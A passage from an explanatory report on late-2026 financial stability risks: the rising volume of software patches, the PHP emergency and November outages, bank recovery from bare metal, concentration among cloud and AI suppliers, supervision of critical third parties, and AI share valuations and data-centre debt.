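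Other suppliers also released many fixes. Google fixed 213 flaws in one release of its Chrome browser on 3 November, and a week later Adobe fixed at least 110 and Mozilla fixed almost 100 in Firefox.

These totals depend on what each person counts. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gave a higher figure for November and called it a record, whereas Otto counted 1,094 and noted that October's total was larger. More importantly, Microsoft bundles its fixes, so a bank might deal with hundreds of Windows flaws by installing one update on each machine. The rise from 100 to over 1,000 flaws therefore does not mean that banks have ten times as many changes to make, but it does mean that each update alters more code, which gives testers more to check and makes it harder to find the cause when something breaks.

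Attackers also use very few of these flaws. From January to early November 2026, suppliers and researchers catalogued about 95,000, but the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, or about one for every 440. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, whom Krebs quoted, concluded that security teams should concentrate on the flaws attackers are using and patch the rest at the normal pace. He noted that 44% of the exploited flaws were in devices at the edge of a network or in tools for managing computers remotely.

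The finance industry's own advice is stricter. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* from FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, tells members to assume that attackers are using a flaw or soon will be. It recommends patching within "hours or days – not weeks", depending on exposure and risk. This rule is better for internet-facing systems, because a bank that waits for CISA to confirm an attack may already have been breached by then. Goettl's approach makes more sense for systems that outsiders cannot reach, and FS-ISAC also puts external systems first.

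FS-ISAC wants banks to limit the damage from patching by automating testing and approvals, which would let them test quickly without testing less. It also wants them to put patches ahead of product launches and non-critical upgrades. In the example above, a bank that postponed 400 other changes would make 600 changes in the month instead of 1,000, and at a 1% failure rate would expect six failures instead of ten.

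Using AI to look for more flaws does not help a bank that is already behind on patching. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC advises that AI-assisted searches are useful only to organisations that can check the findings, discard false alarms and fix what remains.

### The PHP emergency

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. The flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and security agencies told organisations to patch immediately or take their systems offline, as Kelly reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

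Even immediate patching would have been too late to stop some attempted attacks. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Against attacks that early, a bank has to rely on firewalls and on separating its systems so that an intruder cannot get far.

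InfoQ reported that after the release, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right version and how to tell whether it had installed. An organisation without an up-to-date list of its software can lose its first hours this way, before it starts testing.

Switching a service off is the safest way to protect its data, but it disrupts customers more than any other response. In November a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a tool that IT teams use to run networks remotely. Its maker, N-able, took every copy it hosted offline and ordered customers to turn off their own servers, Greig reported. The company had no evidence that anyone had broken into a customer's system. A similar shutdown of a payment system would cause the kind of disruption that supervisors fear.

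### The outages of 11 to 17 November

A few weeks later, several large organisations suffered outages within a seven-day period. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the fullest account. The table lists the causes that the organisations or officials named.

| Date | What failed | Cause given | Link to security patching |
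|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot services | A failed server upgrade, traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix | Unclear: Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which grounded US flights for over four hours | A network malfunction | None reported |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware | None reported |
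| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | None given | None reported |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update | None reported |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue | None reported |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) internal classified network | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency | Yes: the director of national intelligence blamed PHP patching |

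Nobody in authority attributed any of these outages to AI, and Microsoft ruled it out for its own. The US government said it had no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe an indirect connection, in which AI uncovers flaws and the rush to patch them causes glitches, but only the NSA's outage clearly fits that description.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". An NSA source confirmed this to Matishak (2026) in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several more sources. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption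 lasted three days, although intelligence work continued.

AI's part in the NSA case is less certain. The Associated Press reported that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak wrote during the outage that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw in question. Haste may not have caused the outage either, since the network failed 27 days after PHP released its fixes and the NCSC now recommends patching within hours. The case is good evidence that a patch can disable an important network at a well-funded organisation, but it is weaker evidence that patching too quickly was to blame.

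JPMorgan's outage is the only one at a bank. The company called it an isolated bug, unrelated to a cyberattack, and did not mention a patch, but the outage still gives an idea of what a failed patch could do. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks had slow transactions with Chase even though their own banks' systems were working, as Veiga reported in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (2026). Zelle, a service for sending money between people's accounts at US banks, was fully operational, but payments to and from Chase customers could be late.

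### Rebuilding from bare metal

A bank can usually recover from a failed patch by going back to the previous version. A destructive attack may leave no version the bank can trust, which is why Bailey asked for recovery from "bare metal", in which the bank reinstalls everything, starting with the operating system, and then loads its data from backups.

The bank first needs a clean backup. An intruder may have spent weeks inside the network, altering records or hiding programs that the bank then copied into its backups. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but it is missing more of the recent payments. If the last copy it trusts is three weeks old, the bank has to reconstruct three weeks of transactions from the records of payment systems and other banks. It should keep some copies offline or in a form that nobody can alter, so that an attacker who controls the network cannot destroy every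 backup.

Restoring a backup made before the latest patches also brings back the flaws those patches fixed, possibly including the one the attacker used. Staff therefore have to patch the rebuilt systems before reconnecting them.

A bank should also rebuild its systems in a sensible order, starting with the network and the system that controls who can log in, because staff need both to restore anything else. The databases and the main ledger of accounts come next, then payments, and finally apps and websites. Before reopening, the bank has to check its balances against other institutions' records. If it reopens with wrong balances, it will send wrong payments and spread its errors to other banks.

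Regulatory guidance sets a two-hour recovery target for financial market infrastructures, such as clearing houses and payment systems. LCH's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* accepts the target but warns of a trade-off between speed and accuracy when data may be corrupt. It adds that firms typically designed their recovery systems for physical failures. A second data centre that instantly copies every transaction protects well against a fire, but it also copies an attacker's false entries.

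The rules for banks are more flexible. British supervisors have each bank set its own maximum tolerable disruption for every important service. Since March 2025, they have expected banks to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and requires them to test their backup and restoration procedures regularly.

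Real rebuilds have taken far longer than two hours. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to the NotPetya attack in June 2017. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which he presented as a heroic effort. Unlike Maersk, a bank would also have to prove that millions of account balances were correct. The years-long recovery in Britain's National Risk Register is a deliberate worst case, but even ten days would be disastrous for a large bank's customers.

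Banks rarely publish the results of their recovery exercises, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to the targets. A convincing test would start with empty machines, forbid staff to use passwords or tools from the old network, and measure the time until the balances matched. Restoring one file from a backup, or switching to a second data centre that is already running, proves much less. A bank that can rebuild its machines quickly and automatically could also patch more confidently, since it could replace a machine that failed to restart instead of spending days repairing it.

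## How one supplier's failure reaches many financial firms

A bank that has practised rebuilding its own systems from empty machines still cannot rebuild its supplier's. Many banks now rent computing from the same few cloud companies. If one of those companies fails, all its customers lose the service at the same time, however well they run their own systems. Bailey asked firms to prepare for this "simultaneous disruption" in the passage that CIR Magazine quotes.

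An outage threatens financial stability only if its effects spread beyond the supplier's own customers. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of England staff paper, describes how this can happen. Firms that depend on each other lose services, other firms don't receive money they expected, and people lose confidence. Each step happens only under certain conditions, and firms or authorities can interrupt it.

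### From an outage to a loss of confidence

Suppose a cloud company that runs the payment systems of four large banks fails. The banks are in trouble only if they can't quickly do without it. A bank can keep a second copy of its payment system with another company, but Adeney and colleagues point out that several firms may be relying on the same backup provider, which may not have the capacity to serve them all at once.

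The harm depends mainly on how long the outage lasts. Most large payments have to arrive on a particular day, not at a particular minute, so a bank that recovers by early afternoon can usually clear its backlog before the payment system closes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, therefore expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even under severe stress. If the four banks miss that deadline, house purchases fall through and some people's wages arrive late.

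Other banks then run short of money, because banks use the payments they receive during the day to fund the ones they send. A fifth bank that does not use the failed supplier might expect to receive £10 billion on Friday and pay out the same amount, with £2 billion in reserve. If £4 billion of its receipts was due from the four affected banks, it is £2 billion short. It can borrow the money, or it can delay its own payments until more money arrives, but delaying leaves the banks it owes short too.

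Traders have tighter deadlines. When prices move against them, they have to hand over collateral, known as margin, and a trader that misses the deadline can default even if it has plenty of money. In a 2026 speech to a banking conference in London, FPC member Liz Oakes included missed margin calls among the ways an outage could lead to a shortage of cash. Firms may make the shortage worse by cutting their connections to a hacked company, which keeps the attacker out of their own systems but also stops payments that could still have gone through.

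A central bank can stop the problem from spreading at this point by lending to sound banks that are short of cash. The loan doesn't fix the supplier's computers, but it gives the fifth bank time to wait until the other four can pay.

The last step is a loss of confidence. Customers of a bank whose systems are working may withdraw their money if they think their bank could be next. That fear is reasonable when banks share a supplier, since hardly anyone knows which company runs their bank's computers. An outage also blocks electronic withdrawals at the affected banks, so the banks still working may be the first to face a run. Runs can now be very fast. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, worried about its losses on bonds, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

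Deposit insurance helps to prevent this because insured customers have less to fear. Early, accurate statements about which firms the outage has reached also help, but they are hard to make while engineers are still looking for the cause. A bank that says it is safe and then fails will do more damage than one that kept quiet.

### How few suppliers there are

Sharing a supplier makes banks more likely to have outages at the same time, but it doesn't necessarily cause more outages overall. Suppose ten banks each depend on a supplier that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average there will be one bank outage every ten years, whether the banks use ten different suppliers or all use the same one. But the chance of all ten having an outage at once is 1% a year if they share a supplier, and practically zero if they use separate ones.

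Each bank may still be right to choose the popular supplier. If that supplier fails a fifth as often as the alternatives, a bank that switches to it cuts its own risk from 1% to 0.2%. The bank has no reason to leave just because its competitors use the same supplier, even though the group would be safer from a joint failure if some of them went elsewhere.

Some of the best public figures on concentration come from a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three AI model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which Bailey sent to the G20 with his October 2025 letter,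 summarises the results.

The cloud figure is the more worrying of the two if there is a sudden outage. In 2024, outside companies had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier, but the firms rated only about 16% of these as highly material. A bank that lost its AI model then would usually have been inconvenienced at worst. Banks may have started using the models for more important work since then.

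Comparable public figures are hard to find for core banking software, the programs that keep a bank's ledger of accounts. This gap is serious because a bank can operate for a week without a chatbot, but without its ledger it does not know how much money its customers have. Moving the ledger to another supplier can also take years.

The October 2025 report includes a case study of the generative AI supply chain, meaning everything a financial firm relies on when it uses models that produce text, images or code. It divides the chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, models and the applications that staff or customers use. Chips are the most concentrated part, but that matters less for a sudden outage because existing computers keep running if a chip maker stops deliveries.

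The largest technology companies sell both cloud computing and AI models, and banks often reach a model through a cloud service. A bank could contract with two model developers as a safeguard and learn only during an outage that both developers' models run on the same cloud. The FSB considers dependencies on a supplier's own suppliers among the hardest to assess, because financial firms have limited means of monitoring AI companies.

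Supervisors also know little about how financial firms depend on outside AI suppliers. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents collected information on firms' outside AI suppliers, but only a few tried to establish which services were critical. The FSB found little evidence that anyone had studied in depth how easily firms could switch suppliers.

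Defending against AI-assisted attacks could create another shared dependency. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that firms might come to rely on a few frontier AI companies to find and fix flaws in their software. If one of those companies had an outage during a wave of attacks, many banks would lose part of their defence at the same time.

### Where past failures stopped

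The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 hit about 8.5 million devices, including some at British high street banks. Many firms used the same software and it failed everywhere at once, which are two of the features that make a shared failure dangerous. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes and soon explained the cause. Although staff still had to repair many machines by hand, they knew what to do, and customers had no reason to think that a criminal had broken into their bank's systems. Adeney and colleagues judged that the quick resolution kept the failure from threatening financial stability.

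A less famous failure the day before affected a more central part of the financial system. CHAPS, which handles the UK's high-value payments, stopped settling them for four hours because of a fault at Swift, whose messaging service it depends on. In August 2023 a technical problem had stopped CHAPS for six hours. Both times, every payment went through by the end of the day. A missed deadline would have been very expensive, because the Bank of England system that settles these payments handles more than £700 billion on an average day.

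In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, and customers of Lloyds and other British banks had trouble reaching their accounts. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a major cloud outage that month, which affected numerous financial firms, to show how deeply UK finance depends on a few suppliers. Amazon restored most services the same day. The outage seems to have affected banks' apps and websites more than the ledgers and payment systems behind them, which would explain why the disruption didn't spread further.

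In one case, other banks did run short of money. Adeney and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kotidis and Schreft of a cyberattack on an American technology supplier, which left several banks unable to send payments over Fedwire, a system for large transfers run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Banks that the attack had not directly affected then received less money than they expected. They covered the gap by drawing on their reserves or by borrowing from each other or the Federal Reserve, which kept the shortage from spreading. This is probably the best real example of the chain described above. It shows that the middle steps can happen and that ordinary safeguards can stop them.

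Attackers have disrupted markets too. In November 2023, criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against ICBC Financial Services, a securities firm that processed US government bond trades for other traders. The firm disconnected from BNY Mellon, the bank that linked it to the settlement platform for those bonds. Its clients had to send their trades through other firms, which delayed some settlements but kept the bond market working. An attack earlier that year on ION, which supplies software for processing derivatives trades, was harder to work around because ION had few competitors.

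None of the incidents that Adeney and colleagues describe caused a run on deposits, though the International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that smaller American banks had lost modest amounts of deposits after cyberattacks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* concluded in March 2024 that no operational incident in the financial sector had yet materially affected financial stability.

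This record is reassuring about failures that end within hours, have an obvious cause, or leave other firms able to take over. It is weaker evidence about a long outage with an unknown cause at several suppliers. The payment failure at JPMorgan Chase in November 2026 was also brief and affected only one bank.

### What a wider attack would change

Bailey's "simultaneous disruption" would remove several of these safeguards at once. ICBC's clients could turn to other firms because the attacker had hit only one, and banks affected by the CrowdStrike fault could all follow the same published fix. If attackers broke into several suppliers through different flaws, each flaw would need its own fix, and the firms that normally take over would be busy with their own problems. The July *Financial Stability Report* adds that suppliers might not be able to help all their clients at the same time.

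A disruption that is only somewhat worse at each step of the chain could be much more dangerous overall, because the probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose that after a supplier fails there is a one in five chance that payments miss the day's deadline, a one in five chance that this leaves other banks short of money, and a one in five chance that customers then lose confidence. The chance of all three happening is 0.8%. If a wider attack doubles the chance at each step, the total rises to 6.4%, eight times as much.

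A deliberate attack is harder to contain than an accident because attackers can choose when to strike, such as on a Friday afternoon or a day when markets are already falling. They can also alter data while systems keep running. A bank that suspects this may have to shut down a working system while it checks the balances, and other firms may disconnect from the bank without knowing whether they need to. In the Bank of England's middle scenario for frontier AI, large banks strengthen their own defences and the main danger moves to smaller suppliers they share. One of these suppliers could disrupt many firms by shutting down as a precaution.

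The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that advances in frontier AI were tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and suppliers.

Every two years, the Bank has tested parts of the chain in exercises where firms work out on paper how they would respond. In 2022 it asked them to imagine corrupted data in a retail payment system. Adeney and colleagues report that rushing to complete payments by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline. Banks might do better to give customers emergency cash or larger overdrafts so they can keep buying things while staff repair the records.

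The 2024 test cut firms' connection to the system that settles trades in government debt. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), the test found that large payments between financial firms might have no ready substitute, because the services are complex and often built for one client. Oakes said the test also showed that firms needed reassurance from the FCA that their duty to treat customers fairly did not stop them from prioritising the payments that mattered most for financial stability.

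The 2026 stress test comes closest to Bailey's concern, since it assumes a global failure at a cloud company. Firms take part voluntarily. The Bank is using the same scenario in a live simulation with around 40 of the most important firms and infrastructures. It will not publish the stress test's findings until summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

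### What supervisors can demand of suppliers

For years financial supervisors could influence technology companies only through the banks that hired them. A supervisor could tell a bank to negotiate a better contract with Amazon, but a single bank has little power over a supplier of that size. Britain and the European Union have passed laws that let supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly.

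The British law, which dates from 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. The first four designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), Lewis Silkin says it expects more to follow.

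Designated suppliers must follow six broad rules similar to the principles that bind banks, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. They must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, Verdict reported. Supervisors can order a designated supplier to take or stop an action. Banks keep all their existing duties, Thomas points out in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, so a bank cannot excuse an outage by saying that regulators were overseeing its cloud provider.

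The EU acted earlier and more broadly, designating 19 suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). They include the big cloud companies, the data providers Bloomberg and London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms company Orange, and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

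European supervisors can inspect these companies, demand information and fine those that refuse, but they can only recommend changes to a supplier's systems. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. That threat is hard to carry out when much of the banking system depends on the supplier, because leaving in a hurry could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

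Both laws work by naming companies, so they don't cover dependencies that have no obvious company behind them. Banks use a lot of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and anyone can copy. For example, nobody could have designated PHP's supplier before the October emergency. The FSB noted that financial firms have little recourse when such software turns out to have a serious bug.

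They also miss suppliers that seem too small or specialised to designate. CrowdStrike, which caused the most widespread of the failures above, is not among the four suppliers Britain has designated. The trade association UK Finance reads the Bank of England's July report as a warning that designation "is not the boundary of what matters", and mentions telecoms and energy companies, companies that manage other firms' IT, and the developers of frontier AI.

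No specialist AI developer is among the four either. Google makes its own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, so British supervisors can examine how reliably those services run. The law gives them no say in whether a developer should release a model that is good at hacking. The regime applies only to services that designated companies supply to UK finance (HM Treasury, 2024).

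British and European supervisors signed an outline agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on suppliers they both oversee. They may also need help from outside Europe, since the Amazon failure that locked British customers out of their accounts began in Virginia.

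## AI share prices, cross-investment and the debt behind data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the cloud companies that British regulators began to oversee in July, also pay for much of the world's AI computing. In August Bailey also warned about the prices of AI companies' shares and how much these companies depend on one another. By November supervisors were also worried about the debt used to fund new data centres.

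### What "stretched" means

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so investors compare its price with those profits. The simplest measure is the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $100 share in a company that earns $5 a share has a P/E of 20. The forward P/E uses the profit analysts forecast for the next twelve months.

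By this measure, American shares became cheaper during 2026. The forward P/E of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was 17.7 on 5 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). That was its lowest since November 2023 and below its ten-year average of 19.1. Profit forecasts had risen 34% during the year and prices only 7%, which implies a ratio of about 22 in January. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported Yardeni Research's calculation that the ratio had fallen 13.5% by 21 October. That would put it near 19, so it was probably between 19 and 22 when Bailey wrote in August.

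The cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, gives a very different picture. It divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so one unusual year does not distort it much. In early November it was near 39, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026). Edison Group's *Edison explains* puts the historical average at 17 and the peak at 44, reached in 2000 during the dot-com bubble. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) showed that CAPE was still very high on 20 November, after several weeks of falling prices.

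The two ratios differ because profits have grown so fast. With the S&P 500 at about 7,570, its level on 3 November, a CAPE of 39 implies average profits of roughly $194 per unit of the index over the past decade. Profits for 2026 are about $367, nearly twice as much, though part of that gap comes from different definitions of profit. The forward ratio is more useful to someone who expects today's profits to last, while CAPE is more useful to someone who thinks AI spending has inflated them.

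Investors can also compare shares with bonds using the equity risk premium, the extra return they expect for holding shares instead of safe government debt. Nobody can observe it directly, but a rough estimate is the earnings yield (forecast profits divided by share prices) minus the yield on government bonds. A forward P/E of 17.7 gives an earnings yield of about 5.65%. The Culled Criterion reported that ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.86% in early November, so shares offered only about 0.8 percentage points more. In March 2000 the forward P/E was about 25 and the bonds yielded more than 6%, so shares offered about two points less than bonds. By this measure, shares were expensive in November 2026, but less so than at the dot-com peak.

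The Bank of England uses a version of this measure based on CAPE. In July, in its last stability report before Bailey's letter, the Bank found that the extra yield on US shares was edging down towards levels not seen since the dot-com bubble. AI was only part of the reason, because the measure was still around its lowest since 2007 without the 30 shares most affected by AI.

AI companies accounted for about half of the S&P 500's value by late June, up from about a quarter in 2022. An earlier Bank of England article, *All chips in!*, put the share at roughly 44%. These figures depend on which companies count as AI companies, and the Bank's definition is broad. If half the index fell by 40% and the other half did not move, the whole index would fall by 20%, and so would savings held in funds that track it. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's stock markets.

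### How $10 billion comes back as revenue

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI company. The AI company spends all of it on renting computers from the same cloud company, which pays $6 billion to provide them. The table shows what happens to each company's accounts, leaving out tax.

| Step | Cloud company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The investment | $10 billion less cash; a $10 billion stake appears as an asset | $10 billion more cash |
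| The AI company rents computers | $10 billion of revenue, $6 billion of costs and $4 billion of profit | $10 billion of costs; the cash is gone |
| Outside customers come | Revenue continues and the stake may gain value | Customers' money pays the next cloud bill |
| Outside customers do not come | Revenue stops and the $10 billion stake becomes worthless | It needs another investor or it fails |

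After the second step, the cloud company looks healthy because it has reported a $4 billion profit and still owns a $10 billion asset, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If investors expect that profit every year and value the company at 20 times its profits, the deal adds $80 billion to its market value.

If the customers never come, the cloud company writes off the $10 billion stake. After the earlier $4 billion profit, its net loss is $6 billion, which is what it spent on running the computers. The company can survive that loss, but its shareholders may also lose the $80 billion, and the company may have borrowed to buy computers that now have no user.

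Suppliers often help their customers pay. Car makers, for instance, lend to car buyers, which works as long as the buyers have their own incomes. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent to young network companies and lost heavily when those companies failed.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises the concern that cross-investment also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much customers really want AI. The cloud company's revenue, the AI company's valuation and the chip maker's orders may all depend on the same future customers. An investor who owns shares in all three companies is less diversified than they appear. The Bank of England warned in July that bad news could therefore lower expected profits at many AI-related companies at once.

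### Three deals

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. This resembles the example above, except that the investments could cover at most half of the contract. Anthropic would have to get at least $15 billion from customers or other investors.

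Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, announced in September 2025, was much larger. The letter of intent did not bind Nvidia to the full amount, and Nvidia was to invest gradually as OpenAI installed computers that used Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI would pay from future revenues and by selling shares and debt. OpenAI's ability to pay therefore depended partly on investors remaining enthusiastic. If its valuation fell, raising money would become harder just when its customers were bringing in less than expected.

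Nvidia has also supported customers with guarantees instead of cash. In September 2025 it agreed to pay for any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a data-centre operator, could not sell to others before April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave and sold it chips. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for the unsold capacity. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that such guarantees had prompted fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" and that the Bank of England drew attention to them in November.

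### Who pays for a data centre, and who loses

Until 2025 the big technology companies could pay for their AI investment with the cash from their businesses, but that year their spending exceeded that cash. In December 2025 analysts expected the five largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England. The hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after paying for investment, is shrinking as they invest more.

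For financial stability, the safest way for a company to fund a risky investment is with its own cash or by selling new shares, because its shareholders then bear any loss. They can lose everything they put in, but the company has not promised to repay them, so it cannot default on them. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised just under $85 billion by selling new shares in the second quarter of 2026.

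Barclays had projected that the hyperscalers would borrow $240 billion for their 2026 investment through investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. In November the Bank of England expected them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds during the year, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all investment-grade issuance by companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank had by then added SpaceX to its list of hyperscalers, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Adding chip makers and data-centre operators brought the total above what the British government borrows.

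Bondholders lose money on a default only after shareholders have lost everything, and most hyperscalers had low debt and very high credit ratings in July. A pension fund that holds Microsoft's bonds is therefore unlikely to go unpaid even if AI disappoints. It could still lose money if it had to sell the bonds after investors began demanding higher interest.

The risks are harder to trace when a hyperscaler rents its data centre. A developer sets up a company solely to own the project, known as a special purpose vehicle, and that company borrows the money for construction. The hyperscaler signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the building's value. Lenders accept the project because the hyperscaler is financially strong and has promised to pay the rent, but the loan does not appear among the hyperscaler's own debts.

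An invented example shows how a loss would spread. A vehicle spends $10 billion on a data centre. Its owners put in $1 billion, cautious lenders $6 billion, and lenders who accept more risk for higher interest $3 billion. The hyperscaler guarantees that the building will be worth at least $7 billion if it moves out. It does so before the vehicle has repaid any debt, and the building sells for only $5 billion. The $5 billion loss falls as follows:

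- The owners lose their $1 billion.
- The hyperscaler pays $2 billion under its guarantee.
- The riskier lenders get back $1 billion of their $3 billion.
- The cautious lenders get back all $6 billion.

Without the guarantee, the riskier lenders would lose everything and the cautious ones would lose $1 billion. Lenders' losses therefore depend on the exact wording of leases and guarantees that outsiders rarely see.

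Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private credit funds hold much of the riskier debt in such projects, according to Federal Reserve findings described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A fund passes its losses to its investors, but an insurer has to absorb them with its own capital because it still owes its policyholders what it promised. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that private credit's share of AI investment finance rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

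Banks lend at nearly every stage, to technology companies, developers, the vehicles and the private credit funds. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to these borrowers and the utilities that supply them, Lichtenberg reported. Most of that would probably be repaid even if AI shares fell sharply. Some banks still want to reduce their exposure. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been offering portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, according to Faisal. Such sales transfer any loss from the bank to the buyer, and supervisors may know less about the buyer.

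### What the $4 trillion counts

The Bank of England's most widely quoted figure from November is its estimate that the hyperscalers' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The figure is not a forecast of losses, because a hyperscaler that has promised $10 billion of rent over 15 years will get the use of a data centre in return, and a guarantee may never cost it anything.

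Hyperscalers' guarantees will go unused while demand for AI is strong, because they need the computing power and the buildings are valuable. If demand falls, they will have to pay rent on buildings they do not need and also pay out on the guarantees, because nobody else will want the buildings either. The Bank of England described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought it was making stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

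Another weakness is that much of the debt runs for more than ten years, while AI chips may be out of date long before then. The evidence on how long chips last is mixed, because shortages have kept older ones in use. If a company borrows $10 billion for chips, repays it evenly over ten years and finds the chips useless after five, it still owes $5 billion on them. According to the Bank of England, most of the long debt so far has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside. This reduces the risk, although a building can also become outdated if it cannot power or cool the latest chips. JP Morgan estimates that AI chips alone may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years.

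In July the hyperscalers were selling bonds easily, and there was little sign that their borrowing was making credit scarcer for others. By November investors had begun to distinguish between borrowers. Lower-rated AI companies had to pay noticeably more to borrow than before, EconoTimes reported. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, giving a buyer a yield of around 18% if the company pays in full, according to Faisal. That price suggests investors are not confident of being repaid. SpaceX, a much stronger borrower, still raised $32 billion of debt in November to pay for access to chips.

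The FSB's members discussed this debt in Basel on 16 and 17 November. They warned that its rapid growth could leave borrowers struggling to repay, or in default, if AI companies' valuations or earnings fell short of expectations, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). In August Bailey had concentrated on share prices, investors' borrowing and cross-investment, but the November warning was about whether the AI companies and their partners could pay their own debts.

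### Prices since August

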